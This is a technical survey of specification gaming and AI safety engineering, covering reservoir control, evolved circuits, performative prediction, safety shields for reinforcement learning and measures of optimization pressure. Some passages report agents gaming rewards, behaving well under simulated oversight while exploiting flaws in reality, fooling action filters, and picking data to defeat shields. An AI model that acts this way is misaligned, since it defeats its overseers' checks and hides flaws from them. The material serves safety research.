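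Whether a search exploits such a path depends on how it scores the options. A planner that calculates revenue from the model gains nothing by driving campers away, because the number of campers in the model never changes, though it might still do so by accident. But if the operator runs several versions of the controller at different dams for a year and keeps the one that earns the most, this selection favors whatever raises real revenue, including effects that nobody modeled. Reinforcement learning on real results does the same.

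### Hydropeaking

Many hydropower operators store water when electricity demand is low and release it when demand peaks, a practice called hydropeaking. Bozeman, Pracheil and Matson (2025), in *The environmental impact of hydropower*, reviewed 109 articles on how the resulting changes in flow affect river fish. They report that more than 30 percent of US hydropower dams operate this way, and that the flow below such a dam can change sharply several times a day.

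The reservoir's model has one release rate per day. Engineers can use it to forbid a fall from 400 to 50 m³/s between two days, but it cannot represent whether the gates close over ten hours or ten minutes. A rapid fall can leave young fish in pools cut off from the river, a risk on which Bozeman and colleagues found broad agreement. A slower fall gives the fish more time to reach the main channel.

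Adding the speed to the model would not be enough to predict the damage, because the risk of stranding also depends on the slope of the banks, the size of the stones, the season, the time of day and the flow before the change. For larvae of the common nase, a river fish, the risk was highest on gently sloping banks at night, but on steeper banks the time of day made no difference. In winter, many young salmon and trout are at greater risk by day, when they are least active. Stranding also does not always kill. Salmon and trout eggs can survive for several days in moist, unfrozen gravel, but newly hatched fish that breathe through gills survive a few hours at most.

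Sudden drops in flow raise revenue by saving water for more valuable hours, so an optimizer will often strand fish this way, even though it has no incentive to affect them. Bozeman and colleagues write that hydropower optimization decisions underrepresent the environmental effects of flexible operation. Legal limits do little to make up for this. Moreira et al. (2019), in *Ecologically based criteria for hydropeaking mitigation*, found specific legal rules on these flows in only a few European countries, namely Switzerland and Austria, and most of the limits proposed in the literature concern salmon and their relatives.

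People downstream are also at risk. *Caution*, by the Swiss power company BKW, warns bathers that an unexpected power outage can automatically shut down a plant and send the turbines' water through the spillway, raising the river within minutes. This surge is unscheduled, so a clause that restricts only the schedule would not prevent it.

### Circuits that exploited unmodeled physics

Experiments with electronic circuits show that a search can use physical effects its designers never modeled. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used an evolutionary algorithm to configure part of a real programmable chip. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone with 100 logic cells and no clock. The algorithm loaded each candidate onto the chip, measured its output and produced new candidates from the better ones. After about 4,100 generations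 of 50 candidates, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

The evolved circuit used logic cells as analog components with continuously varying voltages, whereas digital designers treat them as switches that output 0 or 1. Thompson also found that holding certain cells at a constant value made the circuit perform worse, even though those cells had no connected path to the output. They probably affected their neighbors through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

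The measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones, so under the original scoring formula, a useless circuit that copied its input to its output earned a small positive score. The search could not get past such circuits, so Thompson adjusted the formula to score them zero.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One of the evolved circuits instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them. Its score depended on the contents of the laboratory, which nobody had considered part of the design.

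Neither circuit did any harm, and Thompson deliberately let the search use whatever the chip could do. But a proof based on ideal switches would not have described how his circuit worked. Both searches also scored candidates on real hardware; in a simulation of ideal switches, electromagnetic coupling could not have improved a candidate's score.

### Verified software in unverified surroundings

Proofs about software also depend on the hardware it runs on. They normally rely on memory keeping whatever the program stored. Rowhammer is a memory fault in which accessing one row of cells very rapidly can flip bits in neighboring rows. An attacker who causes these flips may therefore change data that the proof treats as protected, even though the software has no bug.

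Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending proofs down to the hardware, starting with simple sensors, actuators and memory devices that engineers prove correct from physics. This could bring faults like Rowhammer into the model. They acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not settle every safety question. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that are not contained in the laws of physics.

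More ordinary omissions are also common. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems that run across several computers. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly about the interface between verified and unverified code, and some crashed servers or returned wrong results. The researchers found them by reviewing and testing the code, so the study shows that such gaps exist but not that an optimizer would exploit them. It also gives engineers some idea of where to look, and the researchers' testing tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

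### Predictions that change what people do

People are harder to model than hardware because they respond to what a system does, including what it predicts. A prediction is called performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) argues that this happens whenever a model's predictions concern people. Sometimes that influence is the purpose of the prediction, as when doctors estimate a patient's risk of a disease in order to prevent it.

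*Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the standard definitions. Let θ be a predictive model, D(θ) the distribution of data that results once people start using it, and ℓ(z; θ) its error on a data point z. Two kinds of model are important:

- A performatively stable model has the lowest average error on the data that its own use produces. Retraining it on those data would not change it.
- A performatively optimal model minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ), so it gets credit for making the data easier to predict.

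Suppose the reservoir's controller publishes the probability p that the farm will take water tomorrow, and the farm's staff plan around the forecast. The true probability is 0.6 + 0.4(p − 0.5). A forecast of 67 percent is stable, because the farm then takes water on 67 percent of days, and its average squared error is 0.222. A forecast of 100 percent makes the farm take water more often, but it is wrong, because the true probability rises only to 80 percent. Its average squared error is nevertheless lower, at 0.2.

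*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that stable models can be much less accurate than optimal ones, and that methods for finding stable models can even converge to the highest possible error. This is a reason to look for the optimum if the goal is accurate prediction, but it can be a reason not to if the goal is safety, because looking for the optimum rewards models for influencing people. A stable forecast also influences people, but it isn't selected for doing so.

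*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the process as a cycle in which developers optimize a model and its deployment then shifts the data. The training method determines whether the optimization takes advantage of the shift.

### Hidden incentives in training

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests which training methods lead a system to change its own future data. It calls an incentive hidden if the system could perform better by changing the data but does not learn to do so. An apparently harmless change to the training method can then reveal the incentive.

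In one test, an agent repeatedly chose between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating lowered its immediate reward by half a point but raised its reward on the next step by one point. The researchers trained it to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should always have defected, and with ordinary policy-gradient training it nearly always did.

They then added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best. Large populations now often learned to cooperate. An agent that happened to cooperate had higher rewards later, so the selection step was more likely to copy it, although each agent's learning still ignored the future. Another method, Q-learning, went wrong even without this selection step. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time, because its previous and current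 actions tended to be the same and it credited the current action with the rewards from both.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users become more interested in whatever topics it shows them. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but users' interests changed faster and further. Once accuracy exceeded 60 percent, interests also shifted more than they did under ordinary training at the same accuracy. The simulation included the shift by design, so it is weak evidence of how strongly real recommenders change their users, but it shows that the training method can increase the effect while measured performance stays the same.

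The result also limits the protection MONA's short-sighted training can provide. If engineers train several MONA agents and keep those that perform best over the long term, this selection could restore the incentive the training removed.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender. When Farquhar and colleagues later tried it in a version of the recommender simulation, it at first reduced the drift in users' interests by slowing learning, but eventually it made the recommender more accurate and increased the drift.

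### Modeling people as a set of possibilities

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both accurate and understandable, but they argue that the worst scenarios require an AI system that can carry out complicated plans reliably. They conclude that if such a system is possible, sufficiently accurate world models should be possible too. This does not follow for systems that learn by trial and error. Thompson's algorithm, for example, contained no model of the physical effects it exploited. And even if an AI system has an accurate model of people, that model may be inside a neural network that nobody can audit.

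They propose modeling people nondeterministically. The world model gives a set of possible behaviors for each person without saying how likely each one is, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for all of them. This works well where physical constraints limit what people can do. If the farm's pumps can take at most 10 m³/s and the fish need 40 m³/s, a release of 50 m³/s leaves enough water for the fish however the farm reacts to the forecast.

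Engineers have to exclude some behaviors from the set, such as someone opening all the gates by hand, and a system's own actions might later make one of those exclusions wrong. The method also checks only how people's behavior affects the outcome, so it could prove that the fish have enough water without revealing that a forecast had misled the farmer.

### Penalizing change

In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple proposes a penalty for diverging from the status quo, which is meant to discourage interference with people. Suppose 100 people a week would visit the campsite if no powerful AI system acted, and the penalty is the largest difference between 100 and the weekly number of visitors that the model allows. If the model predicts that number exactly, surges that keep 20 people away incur a penalty of 20. The controller could avoid this penalty by stopping the surges, but also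 by running advertisements that attract 20 other people.

Dalrymple's remedy is the highly uncertain model of human behavior mentioned earlier, under which advertising could not guarantee that the number returns to 100.

Whether the penalty discourages surges depends on how the uncertainty responds to the controller's actions. If the model allows anything from 0 to 200 visitors whatever the controller does, the penalty is always 100, so surges don't increase it. The penalty discourages surges only if the model implies that people stay closer to their usual behavior when the controller leaves them alone. That assumption about how people respond is reasonable, but engineers would have to defend it, and they would still need a workable definition of divergence.

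### Keeping persuasion out of the output

Critics doubt that anyone could write a specification that stops a system from exploiting human psychology. Dalrymple replies that the planner would offer only proofs about its plans. The planner would also stay in a secure computing environment, and only a much smaller policy would leave it. Limits on the policy's complexity would leave little room for hidden messages.

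This restriction is strong for the reservoir. A schedule of 30 releases, each a whole number from 0 to 400 m³/s, can carry at most about 260 bits of information, or roughly 32 characters of text, which is too little for much persuasion. But a schedule can influence people without containing a message, as the one that empties the campsite does.

The restriction is weaker for a policy that talks to people. Dalrymple concedes that if the planner had a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language, the resulting policy would probably try to persuade people once deployed. His safeguard therefore relies partly on keeping such knowledge out of the world model.

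### Removing the incentive along one path

Farquhar and colleagues make this kind of omission on purpose. They call part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if designers find it hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. Their method gives the agent no credit for results it achieves by changing the delicate part.

Let a be the action under consideration and ā a default action. The method scores a by the total reward

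U(a, Z_ā),

where Z_ā is the state that the delicate variables would have reached under the default action. Designers can estimate Z_ā by simulating a trusted policy, by predicting how the variables normally change, or simply by holding them at their current values.

In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. If the calculation holds the person's position fixed, pushing gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. It still takes the short path if the person falls in for some other reason.

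In the news recommender, all three ways of estimating Z_ā reduced the drift in users' interests without much loss of accuracy. Some drift remained because users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests. The method therefore provides safety only if the delicate variables are stable, meaning that actions chosen without an incentive to change them are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues say that stability seems hard to prove.

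The reservoir's operator could use the method by fixing the number of campers when calculating revenue, so that driving them away would not increase it. In the safety check, the verifier should still let that number change with the schedule, because accidental effects matter too. But the operator must not later select a controller by its real revenue, or the incentive to drive campers away will return. The method would not prevent fish from being stranded, since the controller never had an incentive to strand them.

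Using the method in more complicated settings requires a causal graph and some way to observe the delicate variables, which is difficult when those variables are beliefs. Experiments generally cannot measure the required effects over more than one step, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. They must also decide which variables are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision. Designers have to know that these variables exist, but they need not say what state the variables should be in.

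## What reinforcement learning agents learn under a safety shield

A reinforcement learning agent learns from the results of its own actions, so it has to act long before anyone could verify its policy. A shield makes this safer by checking each action and blocking or replacing any that could lead to a violation. The agent can then explore freely within the verified set. But the shield also changes the results the agent learns from, so a policy that is safe with the shield may be dangerous without it.

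### Building a shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues build a shield from a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. The model can omit anything that does not affect safety, but it must be a sound overapproximation of everything that does. Software combines the specification and model into a safety game. On each turn, the environment makes any move the model allows, and the system responds with an action. The system loses if the specification is ever violated. Solving the game means finding the winning region, the set of all states from which the system can guarantee that it never loses, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the system in this region.

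A robot in a row of five cells can move left, stay or move right. Cell 5 is a pit, and cell 4 is icy, so a robot there may slide into the pit whatever it does. Cell 5 is outside the winning region because entering it violates the specification, and cell 4 is outside because no action there is certain to avoid the pit. Cell 3 is inside because the robot can stay there or move left. The shield therefore forbids moving right from cell 3, even though standing on ice does not itself violate the specification.

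The reservoir's control-invariant set comes from the same calculation. Alshiekh and colleagues apply this calculation to a hot-water tank that must stay below 100 litres and never run dry. The valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. Their shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because the tank could reach its limit before the valve is allowed to close.

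### Masking, replacement and projection

A shield can intervene in three ways, according to Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*:

- Masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. If the agent picks actions at random, the shield sets the probabilities of the unsafe ones to zero and rescales the others to sum to 1.
- Replacement lets the agent propose anything, but swaps an unsafe proposal for a random safe action or for one chosen by a failsafe controller.
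- Projection swaps an unsafe proposal for the nearest safe action. If the agent proposes releasing 50 m³/s from the reservoir and the lowest safe release is 180, the dam releases 180.

Projection often uses a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The shield requires

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so the system must approach the edge more slowly as it gets closer. For the reservoir, h could be 100 minus the level in metres, and α(h) could be 0.1h per day. The level could then rise by at most 0.5 m a day at 95 m and 0.1 m a day at 99 m.

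The function is valid only if there is always an available action that meets the condition. During the snowmelt, the level can rise by 0.5 m a day even with every gate open, so above 95 m no release would be enough. Krasowski and colleagues note that suitable functions are hard to find.

### What the agent learns from an override

Let φ(s, a) be the action that the shield executes when the agent proposes a in state s. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the shield as part of the environment. The agent learns from the reward r(s, φ(s, a)) and from next states drawn from P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)). Two proposals in s that lead to the same executed action therefore have the same value.

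Suppose the robot earns one point for every step that ends in cell 3, and a reward loses 10 percent of its value for each step of delay. Staying in cell 3 forever is worth 10. If the robot proposes moving right from cell 3, the shield makes it stay. What the agent learns about moving right depends on how the training algorithm assigns credit:

| Training method | Learned value of staying | Learned value of moving right |
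|---|---|---|
| Credit the proposal | 10 | 10 |
| Credit the proposal, minus 0.5 points per override | 10 | 9.5 |
| Credit the executed action | 10 | Stays at its starting value, here 0 |
| Mask the unsafe action | 10 | Stays at its starting value, here 0 |

If reward is credited to the action an agent proposes, even when the shield substitutes another, the agent learns that stepping towards a pit carries no penalty. A car that heads for a wall at full speed until the shield brakes earns the same reward as one that brakes in the same way by itself. The unsafe proposal is worth no more than the best safe action if the agent could have chosen the shield's action itself. But an agent that is still learning may brake too early or too hard, in which case it would earn more reward by leaving the braking to the shield.

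A reservoir controller could likewise keep releases low while the water rises and let the shield open the gates at the last safe moment. The town would be safe, but the shield itself could raise the release from 50 to 400 m³/s overnight and endanger the campers, because its specification doesn't cover surges.

Penalizing overrides gives the agent a reason to avoid unsafe proposals, which it lacks when the algorithm credits the executed action, because it never observes what the unsafe action would do. Algorithms commonly encourage exploration by starting every action with a high value. If that value were 20 here and the executed action were credited, the robot would keep proposing to move right forever.

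Masking also prevents the agent from gaining any experience of the unsafe action. A neural network would still give that action some value, based on similar situations. Moving right is the best action in cells 1 and 2, so the network might rate it highly in cell 3 as well. That rating does no harm while the mask is in place.

Projection also causes a problem that *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls action aliasing. Many unsafe proposals project to the same safe action and earn the same reward, so the agent cannot learn from the reward that a slightly unsafe proposal is better than a very unsafe one. A penalty proportional to the size of the correction restores this information.

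### Learning to get around an override

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) study overrides of any kind, including interruptions by a human supervisor. They prove that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened, provided it updates on the action executed rather than the one the agent chose. The agent therefore has no incentive to avoid or disable the overrides. The proof requires the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often, but a shield that always blocks unsafe actions prevents this.

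Algorithms that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward take overrides into account. In one experiment, an agent could perform a task in simulation or in reality, and in both it could earn an extra point by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Before letting the agent act in reality, a supervisor simulated its policy, and aborted the real task if the simulated agent exploited the flaw. The Q-learning agent tried to exploit the flaw in both settings, so the supervisor kept aborting the real task. An agent trained with an evolutionary algorithm learned to behave well in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Both results occurred in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable here, despite its lower reward, because its behavior reveals the flaw to the supervisor.

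That supervisor judged the agent by its behavior in a different situation. A shield built from a safety game checks the action the agent is about to take, so the same trick would not work. But if the shield's model wrongly permits a high-reward action, an agent that learns from real rewards will tend to find it. Langlois and Everitt also cite an experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned action filter.

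### Safety and speed during training

The main argument for shields is that they prevent accidents while the agent is still incompetent. Alshiekh and colleagues tested theirs in four settings:

- In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit colored regions in order without hitting walls. One grid also had bombs, on which it could stay for at most two steps in a row, and the other had a moving opponent. Only unshielded robots incurred negative rewards, and shielded ones tended to learn faster.
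- A simulated car had to drive around a block. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster.
- In the video game *Seaquest*, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out. The shield prevented violations without changing the score.
- In the water tank, agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

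Every reported time for computing a shield was two seconds or less. The problems were small and the models accurate, so the results show what shields can do under favorable conditions.

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a quadrotor drone. They used five learning algorithms and trained each configuration ten times. All three kinds of shield prevented every violation, while unshielded agents still committed some after training had converged. On the drone task, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened less often than projection.

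Penalizing overrides improved both replacement and projection, and the penalized agents earned more than the average unshielded agent. Crediting the executed action helped projection but hurt replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest the difference arises because replacement changes actions more, so the agent learns from actions it would rarely have chosen. But in Alshiekh's grid world with an opponent, penalized agents settled on a suboptimal route.

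Both of Krasowski's tasks reward an agent for staying near a balanced position, well away from the safety limits, so the agent gains little by relying on the shield. In the reservoir, by contrast, revenue keeps rising as the level approaches the limit.

### Shields that permit some risk

A shield that forbids every action that could lead to failure may leave the agent with no permitted actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) instead uses probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely a violation is, to control risk during training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two such shields, with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, in a grid world with slippery ground and lava. Both let agents earn high rewards early with few violations. An unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout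 training.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the probability of failure and permit every policy that meets that limit. For example, suppose it rains on half of all Mondays, a risky release on Tuesday has a 0.2 percent chance of causing a failure, and the limit is 0.1 percent. An agent that makes the release only after a rainy Monday has an overall risk of 0.1 percent, as does one that makes it only after a dry Monday. An agent that makes it regardless of the weather has a risk of 0.2 percent. A shield that always permits the release is therefore unsafe, but one that forbids it after rainy Mondays, or after dry ones, blocks a policy that meets the limit. The shield can't distinguish these policies from one week of behavior, because that week doesn't show what the agent would have done in the other weather.

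### When a shield costs no performance

If the specification forbids all failures, a shield need not reduce performance in the long run. Oh and colleagues prove this for a shield that blocks an action only when it would take the agent outside the largest region in which safety can be maintained. The result requires that the agent start inside that region, that the environment not change, and that the same shield remain in use after training.

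Under the shield, an agent can perform as well as the best safe policy but no better, because the shield executes only safe actions and lets every safe action through unchanged. Any learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this type will also converge with the shield.

The experiments used a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. One shield simulated what would happen if the car took the proposed action and then tried to stop. It prevented every violation in five training runs per task. Another used a neural network to estimate safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred with the unshielded methods. Both shields led to final rewards at least as high as those of the unshielded methods. In the circle task, the first shield also sped up learning, probably because fast driving near the wall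 otherwise causes many crashes.

A shield that is too cautious reduces performance. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that stands at the side of the road forever. But a shield that blocks as little as possible gives the optimizer the most room to exploit omissions in the specification. According to the theorem, the agent can reach the best policy the specification permits. For the reservoir, that policy may endanger the campsite or strand fish.

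### After the shield is removed

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured how much agents come to depend on a shield. Their simulated drone had to follow a figure-eight path, with a maximum score of 250. The position limits were 5 percent smaller than the path, so following it perfectly would have broken them. The shield corrected unsafe actions, and the agent paid a penalty proportional to the square of each correction. They then tested each trained controller with and without the shield:

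| Training | Score with shield | Score without shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Shield, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Shield, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Shield, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Shield, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty, the controller relied on the shield so heavily that it could barely fly without it. A penalty weight of 10 preserved the average score, but scores varied much more without the shield. Every controller broke the safety limits when tested without the shield, even those that performed well.

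The table also shows that the controller trained without a shield lost about 10 percent of its score when one was added after training. This was partly because some of its original score came from breaking the limits. Such a controller may also repeatedly attempt an unsafe action that the shield corrects, which makes its motion jerky.

Training with the shield cut the share of training steps that broke a limit from 83 percent to 0.2 percent. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers had softened the limits to keep the shield's calculations solvable. With a penalty weight of 1, the agents reached 80 percent of their final score ten times faster than agents with ordinary training, although each step took about five times as long to compute. On a real drone, training with the shield raised the score by up to 20 percent.

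A shield can also intervene on most of an agent's steps. In one version of a pendulum task in *Learning When to Act* (2026), it intervened on 80.6 percent of them. Engineers should therefore record how often a shield intervenes, because a perfect safety record could be due mainly to the shield rather than to what the agent learned.

### When the shield's model is wrong

Delgrange (2026) argues in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that methods for verifying agents during training often assume an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, or do not scale to large problems. That assumption fails in open-ended environments, where guarantees are most needed.

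*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) warns that a shielded agent may violate its specification if the model is wrong about which transitions are possible. Errors about how likely those transitions are matter less. In the robot example, the shield works whether the chance of sliding on cell 4 is 1 percent or 50 percent, as long as its model includes that possibility. If the model treats cell 4 as dry ground, the shield lets the robot walk onto the ice.

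Alshiekh's construction handles errors in the environment model in a particularly risky way. If the environment does something the model rules out, the safety game used to build the shield counts as won, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the model. The shield then permits every action from that point on. To prevent this, engineers would need to add a monitor that detects the mismatch and hands control to a backup controller.

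Another approach is to learn the model from data and allow for its uncertainty. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a shield that is safe in the real system with a stated level of confidence. As more data improve the model, the shield permits more actions and the agent's reward approaches the best possible.

An agent that influences which data a shield uses can break the shield's guarantee. The adaptive shield in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) must therefore hide past measurements from the agent, which could otherwise select favorable ones. For example, a reservoir controller that could choose which inflow readings the shield uses could pick the ones that make a high water level look safe.

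### Shields for language-model agents

Language-model agents act by calling software tools, for example to read a file or send an email. A shield can check each call before it runs. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of calls, such as requiring a user to log in before the agent opens their records. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a shield that blocks calls that violate the procedures in a manual and gives the model guidance on how to continue the task.

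Rules about sequences are useful because a malicious instruction hidden in a web page can lead an agent through a series of tool calls that each look ordinary. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether a monitor based on temporal logic could detect such sequences in existing security benchmarks. The monitor's generic rules also flagged 29.3 percent of harmless runs, according to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026). If a shield blocked that much legitimate work, operators would probably loosen its rules or turn it off.

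These systems check models only after training, so they provide no evidence about whether language models come to depend on shields. If developers trained a model with such a shield and rewarded it only for finishing tasks, it could learn to propose forbidden calls whenever being blocked did not reduce its reward. Running the model later without the shield would let those calls through.

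## How to measure optimization pressure

Shields, safety margins and penalties leave an optimizer free to search as hard as it can within whatever limits remain. Limiting how hard it searches might reduce the harm from an incomplete specification, but engineers can do that only if they can measure it.

The case for a limit rests on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that Marilyn Strathern later extended this observation to measures in general. High revenue was a fair sign of a well-run month when engineers planned the reservoir's releases, but it is a much weaker sign when a search has picked the schedule for its revenue. The law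 does not specify how much optimization makes a measure unreliable.

### Bits, divergence and ratios

Any measure of optimization pressure compares what a selection process produces with a base distribution, such as the schedules the dam's engineers would have drawn up. The simplest measure counts how many times the process halves that distribution, with each halving equal to one bit. Choosing from the top half is one bit of selection, the top quarter is two bits, and the top 1 in 2ᵏ is k bits.

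The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence extends this to policies that do not simply cut off the bottom of the distribution. If an outcome x has probability β(x) under the base distribution and π(x) under the policy, the divergence is

D(π‖β) = Σ π(x) log [π(x)/β(x)].

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes the outcomes it produces than the base distribution does. Base-2 logarithms give it in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* points out that sampling from a subset of the base distribution has a divergence equal to the negative logarithm of the subset's probability. Choosing from the top 1 in 1,024 therefore has a divergence of 10 bits, so the two measures agree.

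A third measure is the largest value of π(x)/β(x), the largest factor by which the policy multiplies the probability of any outcome. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio under the policy, so it can't exceed the logarithm of the largest ratio.

A common way to apply a known amount of pressure is best-of-n sampling, which draws n options from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. All n options fall below a given rank u (where 0 is the worst and 1 the best) with probability uⁿ. An option at rank u is therefore nuⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before, and averaging the logarithm of this ratio gives

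D = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 100 this is 3.6 nats, or 5.2 bits, and no option becomes more than 100 times as likely. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) showed in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though researchers had often treated it as exact. For example, if the base distribution contains two schedules, each with probability one half, the best of 100 is almost always the better one, and the divergence is only 0.7 nats.

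### The verifier as a selector

A verifier also applies pressure. If one in eight of the engineers' schedules meets the specification, keeping only those adds 3 bits. Taking the best of 100 verified schedules adds another 5.2, for a total of 8.2 bits. Some schedules become 800 times as likely as under the base distribution. A limit on the optimizer's share alone would leave out more than a third of the total.

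Filtering can make a permitted harm more common even if nobody optimizes anything. Suppose 1 percent of the engineers' schedules send a dangerous surge past the campsite, and all of these pass because releasing a lot of water keeps the level low. If one schedule in eight passes overall, 8 percent of the verified schedules contain a surge. A stricter specification forbids more harms, but it also moves the accepted outputs further from the base distribution. If only one output in a million passes, the verifier alone applies about 20 bits of optimization pressure.

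### Small averages and rare disasters

The KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even for a very dangerous policy. Suppose a policy behaves exactly like the engineers 99 percent of the time, and the other 1 percent of the time it causes an outcome that they would cause once in a billion months. This makes the outcome ten million times as likely. It contributes 0.01 × ln(10,000,000), or about 0.16 nats, and the slightly lower probability of everything else subtracts about 0.01, for a total of 0.15 nats. Taking the better of two ordinary schedules has a larger divergence, 0.19 nats, although it can at most double the probability of any outcome.

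*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this weakness can make a KL limit almost useless. The paper treats measured reward as true value plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. If the base policy's measured reward is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average measured reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. When the heavy tail comes from the error, these policies may have no more true value than the base policy.

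For example, suppose an error above t has probability 1/t³ for any t above 1. A policy that produces errors above a million with probability 1 in 10,000, instead of 1 in 10¹⁸, raises the average measured reward by about 150 and has a divergence of 0.003 nats.

Light-tailed errors are less dangerous because a small divergence allows only a small gain in measured reward. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit. Without independence, this can fail. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the error averages zero at every level of true value but occurs only for mediocre options. Selecting hard enough returns mediocre options, because only errors produce the highest scores.

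They also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, neural networks that score a language model's answers. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for high-scoring text found only very improbable sequences. Using the best of them 1 percent of the time would require 13 nats and raise the average score by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it can't rule out heavy tails.

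The KL divergence gives some protection if the error has a limited range. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows that a policy with a divergence of D nats can change the average error by at most M√(D/2), where M is the difference between the largest and smallest possible errors. But if M is $300 million, the damage a flood would do, a divergence of 0.15 nats still allows the average error to change by up to $82 million.

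### Chi-squared divergence over visited states

*Correlated Proxies* recommends a measure that reacts much more strongly to rare outcomes. The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself, minus one, instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π‖β) = Σ π(x) [π(x)/β(x) − 1].

| Selection | KL divergence (nats) | Maximum ratio | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of 2 | 0.19 | 2 | 0.33 |
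| Best of 100 | 3.6 | 100 | 49 |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 4.6 | 100 | 99 |
| 1% chance of a one-in-a-billion outcome | 0.15 | 10 million | 100,000 |

The paper also compares policies by the states they visit rather than the actions they choose. In its simulation of a diabetes patient, the measured reward penalizes the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than usual at each step looks almost normal if you compare only its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a reservoir controller that releases slightly less water each day than the engineers would can end the month with a dangerously full reservoir.

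These choices lead to a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between measured and true reward across the states and actions that occur under the base policy, and express all gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [measured gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

With r = 0.8 and a measured gain of 2, a chi-squared divergence of 5 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.8. At a divergence of 20 the formula no longer guarantees any gain.

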